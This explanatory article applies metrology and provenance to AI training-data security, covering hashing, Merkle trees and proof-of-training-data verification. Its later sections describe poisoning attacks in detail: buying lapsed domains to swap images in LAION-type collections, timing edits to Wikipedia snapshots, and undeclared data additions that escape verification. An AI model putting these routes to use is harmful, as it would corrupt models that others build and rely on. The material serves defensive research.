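# What measurement science can teach about tracing and verifying AI training data

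## Basic ideas from measurement science and from training-data security

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists define units, build the standards that embody them, and work out how far to trust a measured number. Training-data security, a much younger field, is a branch of computer security. It deals with the chance that someone has tampered with the text, images and sensor readings from which AI models learn. Several measurement laboratories have suggested that metrology can help, because metrologists have long worked on how to rely on data that somebody else produced, a problem AI developers now face on a huge scale.

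Suppose a satellite record gives the temperature of a patch of sea on a particular afternoon as 18.4 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.2 °C. Someone who doubts it can ask how the instrument converted infrared radiation into degrees, what source of known temperature it was checked against, who measured that source, and so on back to the definition of the unit. If the satellite's operators did their job, the answers are on file. Now suppose the billions of pages in a language model's training data include a web page about a bay on the same coast, with the sentence "the bay is safe for swimming all year". Someone who doubts the page can ask for its address, the date of the download, and perhaps whether the stored copy still matches what the server sent. It is hard to know what to ask after that, because the sentence does not rest on a calibrated measurement and has no stated uncertainty.

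### The vocabulary of measurement

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, and it must be specified precisely. "Sea temperature" is too vague, because an infrared instrument in orbit measures the top fraction of a millimetre of water, while the thermometer on a drifting buoy measures the water some tens of centimetres down. On a calm, sunny afternoon, the two readings can differ by more than a degree even when both instruments are working perfectly, because they have different measurands.

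Error is the difference between a result and the true value of the measurand. In practice nobody knows it exactly, so nobody can correct for it completely. Uncertainty is the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand, given what the people measuring know. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, stress that metrologists treat uncertainty as a probabilistic statement of belief, and that a measurement without it is incomplete. Standard uncertainty is uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. If the 0.2 °C above is a standard uncertainty and the distribution is bell-shaped, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true temperature lies between 18.2 and 18.6 °C. The error might be only a hundredth of a degree. But a stated uncertainty covers only the effects that somebody thought of, so an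 unnoticed fault in the instrument could make the error as large as three degrees.

Calibration means comparing an instrument with a reference to establish how its readings relate to known values, and with what uncertainty. Adel and colleagues, who work at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain, give the example of a thermocouple, a sensor that produces a voltage which varies with temperature. The voltage can be converted to degrees only after someone has exposed the sensor to a set of known temperatures and recorded the voltage at each. This calibration does not last, because heat degrades thermocouples and makes their readings drift by an unknown amount, which is a serious problem in a nuclear waste store. To correct for the drift, NPL built a small metal ingot into the sensor. The reading levels off while the ingot melts, and because the metal's melting temperature is known,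 the device can use it to recalibrate itself.

A chain of comparisons must end at a reference, which for physical quantities is normally the International System of Units (SI), the modern metric system based on fixed values of physical constants. References are also agreements, and the parties can change them. In October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the highest authority in the field, decided that Coordinated Universal Time will run without further leap seconds from 20 May 2027, according to Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026). It made the change because leap seconds risked causing faults in transport, energy and telecommunications systems, not because anyone had found the old time scale to be false.

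The institutions behind such decisions go back to the Metre Convention of 1875, which created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris. BIPM's *Metrology* (2026) describes the Bureau as the hub of a worldwide network of national metrology institutes. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* explains that each country has one such institute, which maintains the country's measurement standards and provides traceability to the SI at stated levels of uncertainty. These institutes include NPL in Britain, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) in Germany, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, and the National Research Council Canada's *Metrology Research Centre*. A mutual recognition arrangement links the institutes, and BIPM (2026) presents it as a key means of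 getting countries to accept one another's measurement standards.

Most instruments are not calibrated directly by a national measurement institute. A factory sends its thermometer to a commercial calibration laboratory, which compares it with a more accurate one that another laboratory has calibrated in the same way. A result has metrological traceability when a documented, unbroken chain of such calibrations ties it to a reference, with each link adding its uncertainty. White, Neumann and colleagues (2025) note in *Provenance information in metrological traceability* that each stage passes on its result but keeps its detailed records, so people further down the chain typically cannot see what happened further up. The factory therefore relies on accreditation to judge whether the laboratory is competent. Independent assessors regularly examine laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international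 standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, and those that meet it are accredited.

That arrangement is relevant to concerns about AI companies with secret training data because it lets customers rely on work they will never inspect. But it depends on a detailed standard of competence and on a profession of assessors who can inspect the work.

### From web page to trained model

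A pretraining corpus is the text a language model first learns from. Developers measure its size in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) puts FineWeb, a public collection of refined web text, at up to 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without stopping would take about 95,000 years to finish it. Collections with stricter entry rules are smaller but still large. *Common Corpus* (2025), which includes only text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence, has about two trillion tokens.

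The page about the bay enters such a corpus in stages. During the crawl, a program follows links across the web and stores what each server sends back, along with the address and the date. The same address may return something different a week later. Text extraction then removes menus, advertisements and code to leave the prose, though it sometimes leaves in unwanted text or removes prose by mistake. Filtering removes whole documents, such as those in an unwanted language or those that consist mostly of symbols. Many developers also use a small model to score pages for quality and remove those with low scores. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so a press release published on forty sites may appear only once in the corpus.

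The developer then mixes the remaining text with text from other sources and sets the proportions. The model might see an encyclopedia three times, for example, and general web pages once. During training, the developer feeds the mixture to the model in batches and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next token. The page, like every other page, changes a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and no part of the finished model corresponds to it. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that current language models cannot trace their output back to the original sources.

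Outsiders are not much better placed to examine training data. Companies have released the parameters of many models, but Altemir Mariñas, Kucherenko and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, point out that access to the training data has remained limited. They add that even when a developer publishes everything, the quantity makes the data nearly impossible for most researchers to understand. A satellite archive is also far too large to read, but its users manage because the archive's producers attach quality information to the readings.

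After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to give it a particular skill or manner. A fine-tuning set may be small enough for people to read through, which makes it easier to guard, but each example also has more influence on the model.

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data so that a model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker may only want to make the model worse in general, but a more troublesome aim is to create a backdoor, which is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a request or a small mark in the corner of an image. Without the trigger the model behaves like any other, and a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to try it. Standards bodies already treat the threat as real.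 StandICT.eu, a European project that tracks IT standards work, lists a report in preparation on the supply chain of training data. In its description of the report, StandICT.eu treats compromised training data as a demonstrated route of attack and a secure supply chain as an important step in securing the AI system.

### Altered data and unfit data

Whether anyone has altered a data set and whether it is fit to learn from are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Very often, a data set is unaltered but unfit to learn from, or altered but still fit.

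A developer can easily check whether a file has been altered by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. The developer computes the hash when first storing the file and again later. If the two match, the file is the same one that was stored, but its content may still have been bad from the start. If an attacker wrote the page about the bay and the crawler copied it faithfully, every later check will succeed even though the page is poisoned.

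Altering data can also make it more useful. Raw satellite readings cannot be used as temperatures until someone calibrates them, and a web page makes better training text without its cookie notice. Every stage of the pipeline described above alters the data on purpose. To distinguish these changes from unauthorised ones, a defender needs a record of who changed what.

Fitness has no such test, partly because it depends on the task. Adel and colleagues discuss photographs for training a ship's navigation system to recognise other vessels. Photographs from the Antarctic and from warm waters would differ in the types of vessel, the light and the image quality. A model trained on one set might fail on the other, even if every photograph were genuine and every label correct. Adel and colleagues therefore call for training sets to be large and varied as well as accurate. PTB's more elaborate METRIC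 framework, designed for medical data, sets out 15 dimensions for judging whether a data set suits a given learning task (BIPM, 2025). These fall into five groups: the measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. Only the first group is metrology in the traditional sense. A hospital with well-calibrated scanners could still have images of the wrong patients for a particular model.

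### Who has proposed joining the two fields

NPL did much to develop the proposal to extend metrology to data in general. In 2017–18 it began a study of what metrologists needed from provenance, the recorded history of a piece of data. Cheney, Chapman and colleagues published the findings in *Data provenance, curation and quality in metrology* (2021). They interviewed 22 people from NPL and industry, and argued that the principles of metrology must now adapt to digital settings, which they call "data metrology".

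The study's 24 use cases cover many kinds of data: calibration records, stress tests on materials, factory processes, patient records, and old satellite observations to be combined with new ones. None involves a corpus of text for training language models, but two closely resemble poisoning. In "taint propagation", an error goes unnoticed at first and spreads into other results, and the laboratory then has to find and warn everyone who relied on them. A developer who learns after training that one source was poisoned is in the same position. The other case traces a strange result back to its root cause, as a developer must do when a model starts to misbehave. The study also found that the two communities knew little of each other. Interviewees had already heard of PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for recording provenance, only in the life sciences and health.

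NPL has since made the claim about AI explicit. Adel and colleagues want to extend the official vocabulary of metrology to machine learning, with a neural network replacing the usual physical equation, provided that the network's inputs can be traced back to a measuring device. NPL is less guarded in its position paper on the role of national institutes. It argues that the institutes specialise in tracing measurement information from a primary standard to the point of use, and that they can do the same across the life of an AI system to give users quantified confidence in its data and algorithms. The projects it cites concern electrocardiograms, mammograms, wearable sensors and the classification of pollen. NPL also acknowledges that the institutes have far less money and fewer staff than the large technology companies, and it would leave the routine certification of algorithms to others.

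The Canadian contribution is in record-keeping. White, of the National Research Council, and co-authors from the British, German, Brazilian and New Zealand institutes used PROV to describe how an institute checks its primary standard against a control standard over the years. The paper is about calibration data and proposes nothing for AI. But White has co-chaired a session on data quality, semantics and AI at a BIPM workshop, with Cheney among the speakers, so the people who might make such a proposal know one another.

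*Metrology in the Digital Age* (2025), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), reports experts' warnings that AI models are only as reliable as their training data, by which they meant measurement data. Minutes from a 2026 session of the BIPM's governing committee record a task group on safe and trustworthy AI and a March workshop on "AI for metrology and metrology for AI". "Metrology for AI" referred to using metrology to assess AI systems. Similarly, a NIST text reprinted in Quality Digest's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (2026) defines AI measurement science as the study of methods for assessing the properties and effects of AI systems, a definition that covers the finished model but not its training corpus.

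As of late 2026, no metrology body appears to have applied metrological traceability to a text corpus. The nearest attempt came from Google. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) treats WS353, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, as a measuring instrument. It criticizes researchers for routinely comparing two AI systems on such a benchmark without reporting whether the benchmark is fine enough to detect the difference between them, an omission that would be unacceptable for a set of scales. The paper covers only language data used to test models, not the data used to train them. Other authors use "traceability" more loosely. Sun and Li, in *Research on Intelligent Traceability Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, propose a verifiable graph of where data came from and how a system used them, with a blockchain to anchor the records. Such a graph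 records provenance, which could be valuable against poisoning, but it does not provide the chain of calibrations that metrological traceability requires.

The gap may exist partly because the field is young, but the condition in Adel and colleagues' paper suggests a deeper reason. The sea temperature, the electrocardiogram and the mammogram all meet that condition because each began as a reading from a device that somebody could calibrate. A person, or perhaps another language model, wrote the page about the bay, and it is far from clear what quantity that writing measured.

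## Metrological traceability compared with data provenance

Metrologists and software engineers mean different things by "traceable". In software or logistics, an item is traceable if someone can look up where it has been. In metrology, a result is traceable if someone can work out how far it might be from the value that a recognised standard would have given. *Traceability*, by the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), gives both definitions. A data set can fully meet the first definition without meeting the second at all. For example, a developer could record every step the web page about the bay took from the server to the corpus, but that record would not help establish whether the water is safe.

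### The definition, clause by clause

The accepted definition of metrological traceability is entry 2.41 in the third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains on behalf of eight international organisations. Each clause of the one-sentence definition narrows what counts as traceable.

Traceability is a "property of a measurement result". Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) apply this strictly in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*. They say that thermometers, laboratories and companies cannot be traceable, and that the common phrase "traceable to NIST" makes sense only as shorthand for a link to a standard that NIST keeps. They treat a result as a value together with its uncertainty, so the satellite's sea temperature of 18.4 °C, stated with its uncertainty, can be traceable even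 though the satellite itself cannot. On this reading, "traceable training data" is a claim about every item in the data set, or at least every item of some stated kind.

The result must also be one that "can be related to a reference". JCGM's notes allow three kinds of reference: a unit as realised in practice, a measurement procedure, or a measurement standard. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022), a guide for laboratory medicine, lists the certified value of a reference material, such as a solution with a known concentration of lead. Anyone claiming traceability must also state when the reference was used, because standards change. A developer who says that some text came from an encyclopedia has named a source but has not said what, if anything, the text was compared with.

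A "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects a result to its reference. The chain can branch, since a length measurement, for example, may depend on air pressure, humidity and temperature, each with its own chain. Possolo and colleagues ask for traceability of such an input only if changing it would alter the digits the laboratory reports. But no link may be missing from the parts that matter. Ehrlich and Rasberry (1998), in *Metrological Timelines in Traceability*, reject "partial traceability" because neglecting any part of the chain makes the final uncertainty suspect.

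The last clause has each calibration "contributing to the measurement uncertainty". Suppose a national institute's thermometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.003 °C, the comparison at a calibration laboratory adds 0.01 °C, and the comparison at a factory adds 0.05 °C. If the three contributions are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.003² + 0.01² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.051 °C

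Nearly all of the total uncertainty comes from the factory, so Ehrlich and Rasberry let laboratories low in the chain ignore small changes in the standards far above them.

A traceable result may still contain mistakes or have too large an uncertainty for its purpose, as JCGM warns in a note. For example, a thermometer with an uncertainty of 5 °C can give traceable readings but be useless for detecting a fever.

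National standards bodies voted between April and July 2026 on a draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which would move metrological traceability to entry 5.22. The draft would also add an entry for "examination traceability", which applies to nominal properties. These properties have categories but no magnitude, such as a species or a diagnosis.

### Evidence on a continuing basis

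In 1962 the US Department of Defense began requiring its contractors to calibrate their equipment against standards traceable to the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. The auditors who enforced the rule were not metrologists and checked only that the certificates were on file. In *Traceability*, Belanger, Rasberry and colleagues (2001) retell a story from the period that they suspect is apocryphal. A contractor regularly sent the Bureau a set of gauge blocks, which are precisely made blocks used as length standards. The box came back for each recalibration with its seals unbroken, so the company had flawless certificates for blocks it had never used.

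In 1980, Belanger proposed a stricter definition, under which a measurement would be traceable only while someone kept producing "scientifically rigorous evidence" that the process still gave results of known uncertainty. Robert Hebner, then NIST's acting deputy director, proposed nearly the same condition in 1996. The condition was never added to the international vocabulary, and NIST has since adopted the international wording. But it remains part of NIST's practice, because Possolo and colleagues still expect anyone claiming traceability to regularly check both the measuring system and the reference.

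Ehrlich and Rasberry set out this evidence in a metrological timeline, a dated sequence of all the events that bear on a result. For example, a calibration laboratory might send its reference thermometer to a national institute for calibration. Before shipping it, staff measure a stable object with it and with other thermometers that stay behind. After the institute calibrates the thermometer and returns it, the staff repeat their measurements. If the readings agree with the earlier ones, the journey probably did no harm. Possolo and colleagues say the staff should keep using the old calibration values for this comparison, because switching to the new ones could hide a change or create the appearance of one. The laboratory then makes the measurement its customer wants and checks the thermometer again afterwards.

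The thermometers that stay behind should differ in design, so they are unlikely to drift together. If the checks show that the reference thermometer has shifted by 0.03 °C, the laboratory must correct for the shift or add it to the uncertainty. Without the checks, the laboratory would keep issuing wrong values even though its calibration was properly documented.

Training data raise the same timing problem. Suppose a developer's staff review a website in March and find it reliable, but the crawler collects its pages in September. The review is evidence about the site in March. To rely on it for the September pages, the developer would need some reason to think that the site's ownership and content had not changed in between.

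### Recording history with PROV

PROV, the web standard for recording provenance, describes the history of a piece of data using three basic classes. An entity is a physical or digital thing, such as a thermometer or a file. An activity happens over time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened.

Several relations connect them. An activity uses one entity and generates another, which may be derived from the first. Agents are associated with activities, have entities attributed to them, and may act on behalf of other agents. For the page about the bay, the crawl is an activity that generated a stored copy, and the organisation running the crawler is the agent associated with the crawl. Text extraction is another activity. It used the stored copy and generated plain text derived from that copy.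 Someone starting from the plain text can follow these relations back to the crawl.

Not every fact about a file belongs in such a record. Cheney and colleagues count a file's creation date as provenance but not its size, because the size gives no information about how the file came to exist.

White (2025), in *Provenance in the Context of Metrological Traceability*, tried the model on calibration certificates, the documents in which laboratories report their results to customers. Metrologists have been developing a machine-readable version, the digital calibration certificate, for which PTB, the German institute, publishes the format. It has sections for administrative data, measurement results, comments and document details, and it meets the reporting rules of ISO/IEC 17025. White took the terms in the administrative data and the results, and found a place for them in PROV:

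| In the certificate | In PROV |
|---|---|
| Calibration laboratory | Agent, of the type "organisation" |
| Technician and authorising officer | Agents with different roles |
| Customer | Agent |
| Instrument or object that the laboratory calibrated | Entity attributed to the customer |
| The calibration itself | Activity with a place, a start time and an end time |
| Measured values and their uncertainties | Entities that the calibration generated |
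| Equipment and written procedure | Entities that the calibration used |
| Temperature, humidity and similar conditions | Entities that influenced the result |
| The certificate | Entity with its own identifier, attributed to the laboratory |

White thinks that a history of the certificate alone is "insufficient" for traceability, and therefore also wrote the history of a single result, the length of a tungsten carbide gauge block. The Canadian institute measured the block, which has a nominal length of 7 mm, with three lasers. The institute calibrates its lasers against its own atomic clocks, which ties the block's length to the definition of the metre. The block measured 2 nanometres longer than its nominal length, with an expanded uncertainty of 31 nanometres. Expanded uncertainty is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a chosen factor, often two, to give a wider interval that is more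 likely to contain the true value.

This example shows that a good history can still omit important numbers. White records that the block's temperature influenced its length, but doesn't give the temperature. At the expansion coefficient in the record, a 7 mm block grows by about 30 nanometres for each degree of warming, so an error of one degree would be about as large as the whole stated uncertainty of 31 nanometres. The record also omits the multiplying factor, which another laboratory would need to combine that uncertainty with its own. A PROV record can include both numbers, but it can be valid without them.

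White's sample record for a certificate also contains an error, because one line records that the certificate generated the activity rather than the other way around. Software could catch this, since PROV has formal rules about which records are valid. But rules of this kind could not detect that a technician had misread the length of the block.

### Four cases that separate the two ideas

A file can be correctly signed and still contain false content. Suppose the tourist office of the town by the bay publishes the swimming page with a digital signature, which shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature is valid, but the page is wrong because the bay has a dangerous current every winter. The file includes no comparison between its claim and the actual conditions in the bay. A signed calibration certificate could also contain a false number, but its readers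 would know what was compared with what and could have someone repeat the comparison.

A thermometer may still work perfectly after a flood has destroyed its certificates. Its readings are correct but no longer traceable, because nobody can document the chain of calibrations behind them. A new calibration makes future readings traceable, but it does less for old ones because it shows only how the thermometer behaves now. To argue that it behaved the same way last year, the owner would need surviving records of earlier checks. A developer who acquires an excellent archive of unknown origin is worse off, because no laboratory can recalibrate it. Missing records also look much the same whether a flood or an intruder destroyed them.

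Data can have a complete history and still lack metrological traceability because there is no reference to compare it with. Suppose a company pays people to label 10,000 online comments as rude or polite, and logs who gave each label, when, and under which version of the instructions. No comment is accepted by everyone as the standard of rudeness, so the labels have no reference, and further logging will not supply one. Possolo and colleagues accept that even a category can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, although never to the SI. Their example is the identification of one base in a strand of DNA, where chemists have a standard for comparison and can express their uncertainty as probabilities, such as 93% for adenine. Metrologists have started to consider whether they can do something similar for AI. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026),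 a workshop on AI in November 2025 convinced the working group on uncertainty, which held it, that metrological principles could help assure the quality of AI data and that uncertainty matters in classification.

A calibrated result stops being traceable when its uncertainty is left out. Suppose someone copies a satellite reading of 18.4 °C into a spreadsheet without its uncertainty of 0.2 °C. The instrument, the calibrations and the reference all still exist, but the next user cannot decide whether a buoy reading of 18.8 °C contradicts the satellite. Strictly speaking, the number alone is no longer a measurement result, so it is not traceable either. Something similar happens when an image classifier labels a photograph "ship" with 62% confidence and an engineer exports only the label. If someone has kept the provenance, a user can easily find the missing figure and restore it.

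### Whether history is enough for security

White treats provenance as part of metrological traceability, though metrologists rarely record it in a structured form. A documented chain must show which instrument was compared with which standard, when and by whom. Those facts are provenance, so a result without a recorded history cannot be traceable. Provenance alone is not enough, however. The labelled comments have a full history but are not traceable, because they have no reference.

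A calibration chain ends at the measurement result. Copying, resampling and mixing the result into a training set all come later, and an attacker can interfere at any of those stages. If someone changes 18.4 to 21.4 in a stored file, the calibration certificates for the original reading all remain valid. So even data that began as impeccable measurements need a recorded history that covers these later stages.

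A security specialist might go further and argue that the history is all a defender needs. Poisoning is deliberate, and the practical questions are who could have written to the data and when. If a developer learns that an attacker controlled a website from 3 to 9 May, staff can find and remove everything the crawler took from it that week, then retrain the model. They need addresses and dates for this, but no measurand, unit or uncertainty. The history can also help to distinguish a planted falsehood from an honest mistake, which calibration cannot do because it deals only with the size of an error.

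Cheney and colleagues offer some support for this view. They doubt that provenance has a universal definition, and advise people to decide what to record based on how they will use it. Logging when each process starts and ends is enough to find bottlenecks in a factory, but spotting suspicious file access on a computer requires logging every time a program reads or writes a file. A developer worried about poisoning could follow the same advice and build a record for that purpose alone, without any metrology.

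But Cheney and colleagues also warn that people can collect a great deal of provenance and learn nothing from it, which could easily happen with poisoning through the open web. An attacker can publish a page and wait for the crawler, without breaking into anything. The page's provenance record will be complete and true, and will look like the records of millions of harmless pages. It becomes useful once somebody has a reason to suspect the site. Provenance is therefore excellent for limiting the damage after poisoning is discovered, and for exposing unauthorised changes. When the poison arrived by an ordinary route, defenders usually have to discover it by examining the content or the model's behaviour, and they again need something to compare these with.

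### What a claim of traceable training data would have to specify

Possolo and colleagues list six elements that all valid claims of traceability share. They hold the provider of a result responsible for supporting the claim and the user responsible for judging it, and they do not accept a report number as sufficient proof. The table below adapts these elements to training data and adds two that matter for security: what happened to the data afterwards, and who may inspect the evidence.

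| The claim must specify | For the sea temperature | For a corpus containing the page about the bay |
|---|---|---|
| The property, and the items it covers | Temperature of the top fraction of a millimetre of water, for each reading | Either that each text matches what the server sent, or that its statements are accurate |
| The measuring system | The infrared instrument and the method for converting its signal to degrees | The software or people that checked the texts, and their instructions |
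| The result and its uncertainty | 18.4 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 °C | The estimated share of texts that fail the check, with an uncertainty |
| The reference, as it stood when the comparison took place | A source of known temperature, with its link to the SI and the calibration date | For matching, a fingerprint computed at download; for accuracy, a reference that the developer must name and defend |
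| Evidence that the measuring system stayed stable | Repeated checks before and after launch | Repeated checks on the same set of texts, especially after software changes |
| Evidence that the reference stayed stable | Records of checks on the temperature source | Dated versions of the reference, with the changes listed |
| What happened afterwards | Each processing step from reading to published product | Each step from download to training, with the agent responsible |
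| Who makes the claim, and who may inspect the evidence | The satellite's operator; its users | The developer; named outside assessors, with their terms of access |

A developer with good records could complete the right-hand column today for the modest claim that the texts match what the servers sent, but could not fill in the reference for the claim that the texts' statements are accurate. Ehrlich and Rasberry's rule for such gaps is that anyone who leaves out a component should state which one and why.

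## Keeping the record unbroken from web page to trained model

The claim that a corpus matches what the servers sent is more credible if outsiders can check it without trusting the developer at each step. Cryptographers worked out most of the necessary tools decades ago. With them, a developer can build a chain of records from the crawl to the finished model, so that later tampering can be detected. The chain resembles a chain of calibrations, except that each link either passes or fails verification and adds no uncertainty.

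### Building the chain

The chain begins with a cryptographic hash of each page, which the crawler should compute as soon as it stores the page. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash however long the page is, and nobody knows a practical way to make two pages with the same hash. The hash should also cover the page's address and the time of download, or somebody could attach a genuine page to a false date.

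The hashes of a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes, which is a lot to publish and check. The developer can combine them in a Merkle tree. A program hashes them together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. A change to any document changes the root, so the developer can commit to the whole set by publishing those 32 bytes.

Suppose the page about the bay is the third document in a set of eight, and the tourist office wants proof that it is there. The developer sends three hashes: that of the fourth document, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The tourist office hashes its page, then combines the result with the fourth document's hash, then with the hash of the first two, and then with the hash of the last four. If the final hash equals the published root, the page is in the set.

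Each extra hash doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. For a billion documents the calculation is

log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9

so the proof takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A set a thousand times larger would need only ten more. The tourist office does not have to see any of the other documents.

A developer can prove that a document is absent by sorting the fingerprints before building the tree, then showing that the two entries on either side of where the document's fingerprint would fall are neighbours. But this works only for an exact copy, because a page with one extra comma has a completely different fingerprint. A developer who has removed a poisoned page can therefore prove that this version is gone, but a near-copy may remain in the corpus.

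Extraction, filtering and deduplication deliberately change the data, so each produces a new root. An attestation is a signed statement of what a processing step took in, what it did and what it produced. For text extraction, it would contain the root of the stored pages, the hash of the extraction program and its settings, and the root of the resulting texts. The attestation for filtering must then start from the root of those texts. An auditor can check that each step's input root matches the previous step's output root, and can rerun the extraction program on some of the pages to see whether it produces the same texts.

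A dishonest developer could still sign two different histories and show them to different auditors. To prevent this, the developer enters each attestation in an append-only log, a public register that people can add to but can't delete from unnoticed. The log's operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes its root. Anyone who saved last month's root can ask for a short proof that this month's tree contains everything the old one did. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates. The protection depends on outsiders saving the old roots and comparing them.

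Finally, the developer hashes the files that contain the model's parameters and signs a statement that links this hash to the root of the training data and to the training code. This is the weakest link in the record because it is the hardest to check by repeating the work. An auditor can repeat text extraction cheaply and expect the same result, but retraining a large model is very expensive, and small variations in the hardware mean that two runs never end with exactly the same parameters. The signature therefore identifies who claims that these data produced this model, but an auditor needs other evidence that the claim is true.

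### Where the chain broke in 2023

An attacker who acts before anyone computes the first hash can poison the data without breaking the chain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two such attacks in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and worked out what they would have cost.

Many large image collections were distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, because the people who compiled them could not afford to store the images or had no right to republish them. Each user downloaded the images separately, perhaps years later, and could not be sure that an address still returned the picture the compiler had seen. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can register the name and serve a different picture under the old caption.

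Carlini and colleagues found that $60 spent on lapsed domains would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images each. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older collections had a larger share of their images on lapsed domains. The share was 0.71% for LAION-400M, which dates from 2021, and 6.48% for PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, about 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for under $1,000 in total.

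The researchers then bought six lapsed domains for each of ten collections to see whether people were still downloading the images. Their server returned an error message to every request, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also searched two collections for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

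The other weakness concerned Wikipedia, which forbids crawling its live site but publishes regular snapshots. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so an attacker could have predicted that moment, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in 35 other languages, with a median of 8.2%. They based these figures on edit histories and made no edits. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would have kept the numbers lower. Hashing would not have detected the poisoning, because a poisoned snapshot matches what Wikipedia published.

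After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the image collections began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Large text corpora such as FineWeb and Common Corpus are distributed as finished text, so every user can get the same files. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They calculated that a delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

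Checking hashes can discard many usable images, though. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the collection, matched their original hashes. Many of the online images that didn't match may only have been resized or saved in another format. Looser fingerprints tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match one.

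People also have to check the hashes. PubFig and another collection of faces already included them, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could verify them. Three large collections released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

Hashes cannot expose a page that an attacker poisoned before the crawl, because nobody has a trusted original of the whole web to compare with. Comparing snapshots of the page from different dates may reveal that it changed.

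### Proving which data produced the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data" to strengthen the link between data and model. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved at intervals). The verifier then has to decide whether the transcript is true. Rerunning all the training would be far too expensive. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this would have to spend as much on computing for its audits as all the developers together.

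They rely on cheaper tests, one of which makes it hard to invent a data set afterwards. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a freely chosen number *r*, and hashes the whole string to get a seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it trains on the documents. Changing one letter in one document would completely change the order. If the checkpoints fit the order the seed determines, the developer almost certainly settled on those documents before training began.

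To see whether they fit, the verifier uses a side effect of learning. A model is a little better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the advantage is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where "loss" measures how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest transcript, M is on average highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the document. Checkpoints that somebody made up do not show this pattern. The verifier can test a random 1% of the documents, and the new tests together cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. If part of the run still looks suspicious, the verifier can retrain just that part and see whether it ends close to the next checkpoint.

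Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The tests exposed a transcript spliced from two runs and another with artificial checkpoints. Secret additions to the data were harder to find, because a verifier cannot test the model's memory of documents that were never declared. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one part of the training, the memory test showed nothing unusual. But the parameters had changed suspiciously fast during that part, and repeating that part of the training confirmed that something was wrong.

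At that run's batch size, 5% of a stretch is roughly 25 million tokens, and a backdoor may need far fewer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also assumes that the developer is lying, but when someone poisons data through the open web, the developer is usually a victim. The declared data includes the poisoned page and the model did train on it, so even a perfect proof of training data would only confirm that the declaration was accurate. Once somebody discovered the page, though, the proof would show which models had trained on it.

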